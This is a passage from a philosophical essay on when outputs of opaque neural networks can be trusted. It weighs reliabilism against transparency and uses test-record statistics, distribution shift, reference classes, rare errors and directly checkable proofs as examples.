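The main rival view is that justification requires transparency. In Durán's formulation, a person may believe an output only if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and the person has reason to accept that account. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi 2025) describes a tool that measures how much each input influenced a decision. A classifier had labelled a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 reported low incomes. The tool attributed the decision mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, not his ethnicity or country of origin. This is useful, especially to someone worried about discrimination, but it doesn't establish whether his income was low.

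Durán and Pozzi object that an explanation tool may itself be wrong. Checking it with a second tool doesn't solve the problem, because the second tool needs checking too. The misleading direction in GPT-2 showed that such errors do happen. But reliabilism faces a similar regress in its chain of reliable methods, so the objection is a poor reason to prefer one view to the other. In practice the two views can work together, since researchers can test an explanation tool on networks whose workings they already know and rely on it if it does well.

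A more permissive view draws on the philosopher Tyler Burge, who argued that people are entitled to rely on their senses and on what others tell them, without first collecting evidence, unless they have a reason for doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended this view to simulations, whose results they see as supported by the experts who built the simulation, its methods and its underlying mathematics. The encyclopedia also attributes to Beisbart the view that people can trust simulations on the assumption that they work, which sets a weaker condition for trust than the version that Buijsman and Durán discuss.

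Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject this approach and argue that trust should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. Burge held that a computer that helps to prove a theorem merely passes on the support that mathematics provides. They reply that a simulation adds approximations, adjusted parameters and untried combinations of programs, and that each of these needs its own evidence. The objection is stronger for a trained network. Its builders can vouch for the data and the training procedure, but they did not choose the internal representations, so they can offer no support for those.

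### What 3,000 successes establish

Evidence of reliability usually comes from tests, and a simple calculation shows how much a perfect result is worth. Let p be the chance that a network makes an error on any one use. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing n of them without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 3,000 and p = 1/1,000, this is about 5%. If a network passes all 3,000 tests, we can therefore rule out error rates above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, meaning that a network with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

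| True error rate | Chance of passing all 3,000 tests | Expected errors in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |

So a million uses could still produce 1,000 errors. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

Even the weaker bound holds only if the testers can recognise a wrong answer and draw their cases at random from the same mix of cases the network will be used on. Forecasts for 3,000 consecutive hours wouldn't be a random sample, because one weather system can last for days and forecasts made during it would succeed or fail together.

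In *Can we trust Big Data?*, Symons and Alvarado raise another difficulty for testing software. Programs contain many conditional steps, where the data determine what the computer does next. Each step can double the number of routes through the program, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ routes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Every ReLU in a network is a step of this kind. The bound above still holds, because a random sample can estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use without covering every route. But the sample provides almost no information about routes that are rare in ordinary use, and a change of conditions can make those routes common.

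### When conditions change

The Ariane 5 rocket is an example of such a change. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes how engineers reused guidance software that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and on its first flight, in 1996, the value for its horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest number the software's storage format could hold. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. However many times Ariane 4 had flown safely, those flights could not have bounded the risk for Ariane 5, because none of them had produced a value that large.

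Durán treats reliability as conditional. An indicator that supports trust in one setting supports it in another only if the methods behind it work there too. If a face recognition system was built for uncovered faces and people start wearing masks, users should suspend their trust until people stop wearing them or developers adapt the system, but they needn't conclude that it was never reliable.

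This is sensible advice for people who know which changes matter. A mask obviously hides the mouth, but other important changes are harder to notice. Durán also mentions a network that learned to tell huskies from wolves partly by the snow in the background. Because the animals looked the same in summer and winter, its users could have switched from winter photographs to summer ones without realising that the bound from past tests no longer applied.

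### Which cases should count?

A network's error rate depends on which cases it is measured on. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman has made this point about reliabilism in general, as Durán notes. Suppose a network reads 10,000 medical scans. It gets 1% wrong on the 9,900 from an old scanner and 40% wrong on the 100 from a new one, for a total of 139 errors, or about 1.4%. A patient on the new scanner should care about the 40%. The patient may also belong to a narrower group with a different error rate, such as people over 80 on the new scanner. If the groups keep shrinking, each eventually contains one patient, and the network is either right or wrong about that patient.

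A reasonable rule is to divide cases by whatever affects the errors, but someone has to know or guess what that is. NarxCare, a system that US doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her record included drugs prescribed for her pets. The system might have been reliable for patients in general but unreliable for owners of sick animals, a group its developers had apparently not considered.

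Durán treats this as a missing indicator and wants the relevant community to debate and cross-check critical outputs, and to be able to overrule the other indicators. Checking Kathryn's medical history would have corrected the mistake, but it would not have identified the next overlooked group.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys had earlier given up on transparency for computational science and favoured a form of reliabilism, but in a 2020 talk he argued that reliabilism is the wrong theory of justification for neural networks. He objected that a single error can be serious enough to destroy trust in a system even though it hardly changes the error rate. Durán illustrates this with a police face recognition system that almost always identifies the right suspect but then picks out an innocent person.

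Part of the worry is about the consequences of errors. Suppose System A makes an error once in 100 uses, at a cost of €100, and System B once in 10,000 uses, at a cost of €1 million. Over 10,000 uses, A's errors should cost about €10,000 and B's about €1 million, even though B makes errors a hundred times less often. Nobody should choose between them by error rate alone. A reliabilist can accept this without changing their account of justified belief, because it is a point about when to use a system.

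Humphreys also meant that a serious error can undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about", which is more troubling for reliabilism. A child who recites the multiplication tables perfectly and then says that 7 × 13 is 4 has probably memorised the tables without learning to multiply. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a similar failure in networks. Researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label a scene as a toaster, whatever else was in it. One such mistake barely affects the error rate, but on this reading it matters as evidence about the network's internals. It suggests that the network recognises objects differently from how people had assumed from its record, so the record is a weaker guide to untested cases.

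Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error disappears when someone runs the program again under similar conditions, it was bad luck, and trust can continue. This would cover a temporary hardware fault but few errors in a trained network with fixed weights, which normally gives the same output for the same input and so repeats its mistakes.

To correct systematic errors, Durán would have users replace a faulty indicator when a better one is available. For the face classifier, this means replacing facial measurements with measures taken from theories of crime, so the remedy again depends on having a theory.

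Durán also objects that Humphreys expects more certainty than any account of justification could provide, and argues that an error may only limit where a system is reliable. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug helped patients, but it can make people more vulnerable to other viruses, which is dangerous for those with weak immune systems. Durán would still trust the system for everyone else. He can do so because doctors understand the drug's effect on the immune system well enough to say whom it endangers. Nobody could set similar limits on the toaster error with much confidence because, as Koskinen notes, it is not entirely clear why the patch works.

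### Who answers for an opaque instrument?

Scientists may need more from one another than reliability. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. A colleague who invents data betrays the people who relied on them, whereas a car that won't start only disappoints its owner. Koskinen reports that philosophers who study the social side of science widely agree that research depends on trust in this fuller sense. No member of a large team can check everything the others do, so each has to trust that the rest are honest and careful.

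A biologist who can't explain how a sequencing machine works can trust the engineers who understand it and take responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that this kind of trust isn't possible when a network is opaque to everyone, because nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it, and the network can't take any itself. She thinks computational reliabilism doesn't solve this problem, because it explains why people may rely on a network but not whom they can trust.

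Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and a network could count as one extended agent, with the scientist responsible for both. Some versions require the scientist to be able to monitor the network, which is impossible here. Andy Clark's version drops this requirement, but she thinks it then no longer fits the account of trust it was supposed to save.

Koskinen's argument seems to assume that people can answer for an instrument only if they know how it works. Yet the doctors who run a drug trial can answer for how they chose the patients, measured the effects and reported the harms, even if nobody knows how the drug works. A network's developers can likewise answer for their data, their tests and the limits they state. Koskinen's point about value judgements is harder to answer. Developers of a network that detects tumours can set the balance between missed cancers and false alarms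 for patients as a whole, but training may have made the network miss more cancers in some groups than in others without anyone deciding that it should. The developers can take responsibility for differences they have measured, but they can't honestly vouch for the network in groups they never tested.

### An output that anyone can check

Some outputs can be trusted even if their source is neither reliable nor responsible, because they can be checked directly. If a network factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer, regardless of how the network found it.

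Even very long mathematical proofs can be checked in the same way. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nobody had to find out what Claude's internal activity represented, but people do have to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement matches Riemann's conjecture. Computational reliabilism explains well why they may trust the checker, which is far simpler than the model and has a long track record.

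Few outputs in empirical science are this easy to check. A check has to cover the whole claim, and a simulated storm can conserve mass and still be wrong in other ways. The check also has to come before anyone acts on the output, but a town must decide whether to evacuate before the weather shows whether the storm forecast was right. A check that comes too late for one decision can still add to a track record that supports later ones.

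### A long record in similar conditions

Much of the trust in learned weather models rests on a record of accurate outputs. That trust is reasonable without validated internal representations if three conditions hold. The record must be long enough to show that the error rate is one users can tolerate. A run of 3,000 successes may be long enough for a tool that sorts photographs but far too short for one that makes a million decisions about medication. The cases in the record must also resemble future cases. Finally, someone must keep comparing outputs with the right answers to notice if accuracy falls. This is easy for weather forecasts, which can be checked within days, but much harder for a prediction that a cancer will return within ten years.

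Inspecting a model's internals is still useful, because it can suggest which tests to run and reveal a shortcut before it causes harm. If users of the husky classifier had known that it relied on snow, they would have known that it might fail on summer photographs. They could also have discovered this by testing it on such photographs, if they had thought to. Inspection is therefore good practice, but it is not necessary for trusting the outputs while conditions stay the same.

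### Neither a check nor a record

Outputs are difficult to trust when nobody can check them in time and they fall outside any relevant record. Examples include a learned model's projection of the climate in 2100 and its intensity forecast for a storm stronger than any before. Outputs with a record can be difficult too, because a record that is too short for the stakes is little better than none, and a long one stops helping once conditions change in a way that matters.

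Even in these cases, other evidence can sometimes take the place of validated internal representations. Researchers can withhold extreme cases from training and test whether the network handles them, or test its response to disturbances whose outcome theory predicts. They can also check whether an independent method gives the same answer. If this evidence is good enough, people may trust the output for a particular purpose without knowing what any internal state represents.

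When a model's record of accurate outputs is not enough to justify trust, the main remaining source of evidence is the inside of the network, and a validated representation could provide a reason for trust. Suppose probes and interventions showed that a storm model computes its winds from the balance between pressure and rotation, and physicists know that this balance also holds in stronger storms. Researchers would then have some reason to believe the model's winds for a storm stronger than any in its record. They would need the physics because the probes and interventions alone would show only that the network had used a relationship that held in past storms. They would also need evidence that the network still computes the balance correctly at higher wind speeds, because the physics alone would support the law but not the forecast.

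Outputs can be trusted without validated representations when people can check them directly or the model has a sufficient record in similar conditions. Validation is necessary only when both are missing and no theory-based test or independent method can take their place, and even then it is not sufficient. Inspection can justify distrust more easily than trust, because one finding that a network depends on snow, or on a relationship that will fail in a warmer climate, is enough to reject its output for the new conditions. If inspection finds no such fault but there is also no positive reason to trust the network, a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall should treat its projection as one possibility to prepare for, not as a forecast.
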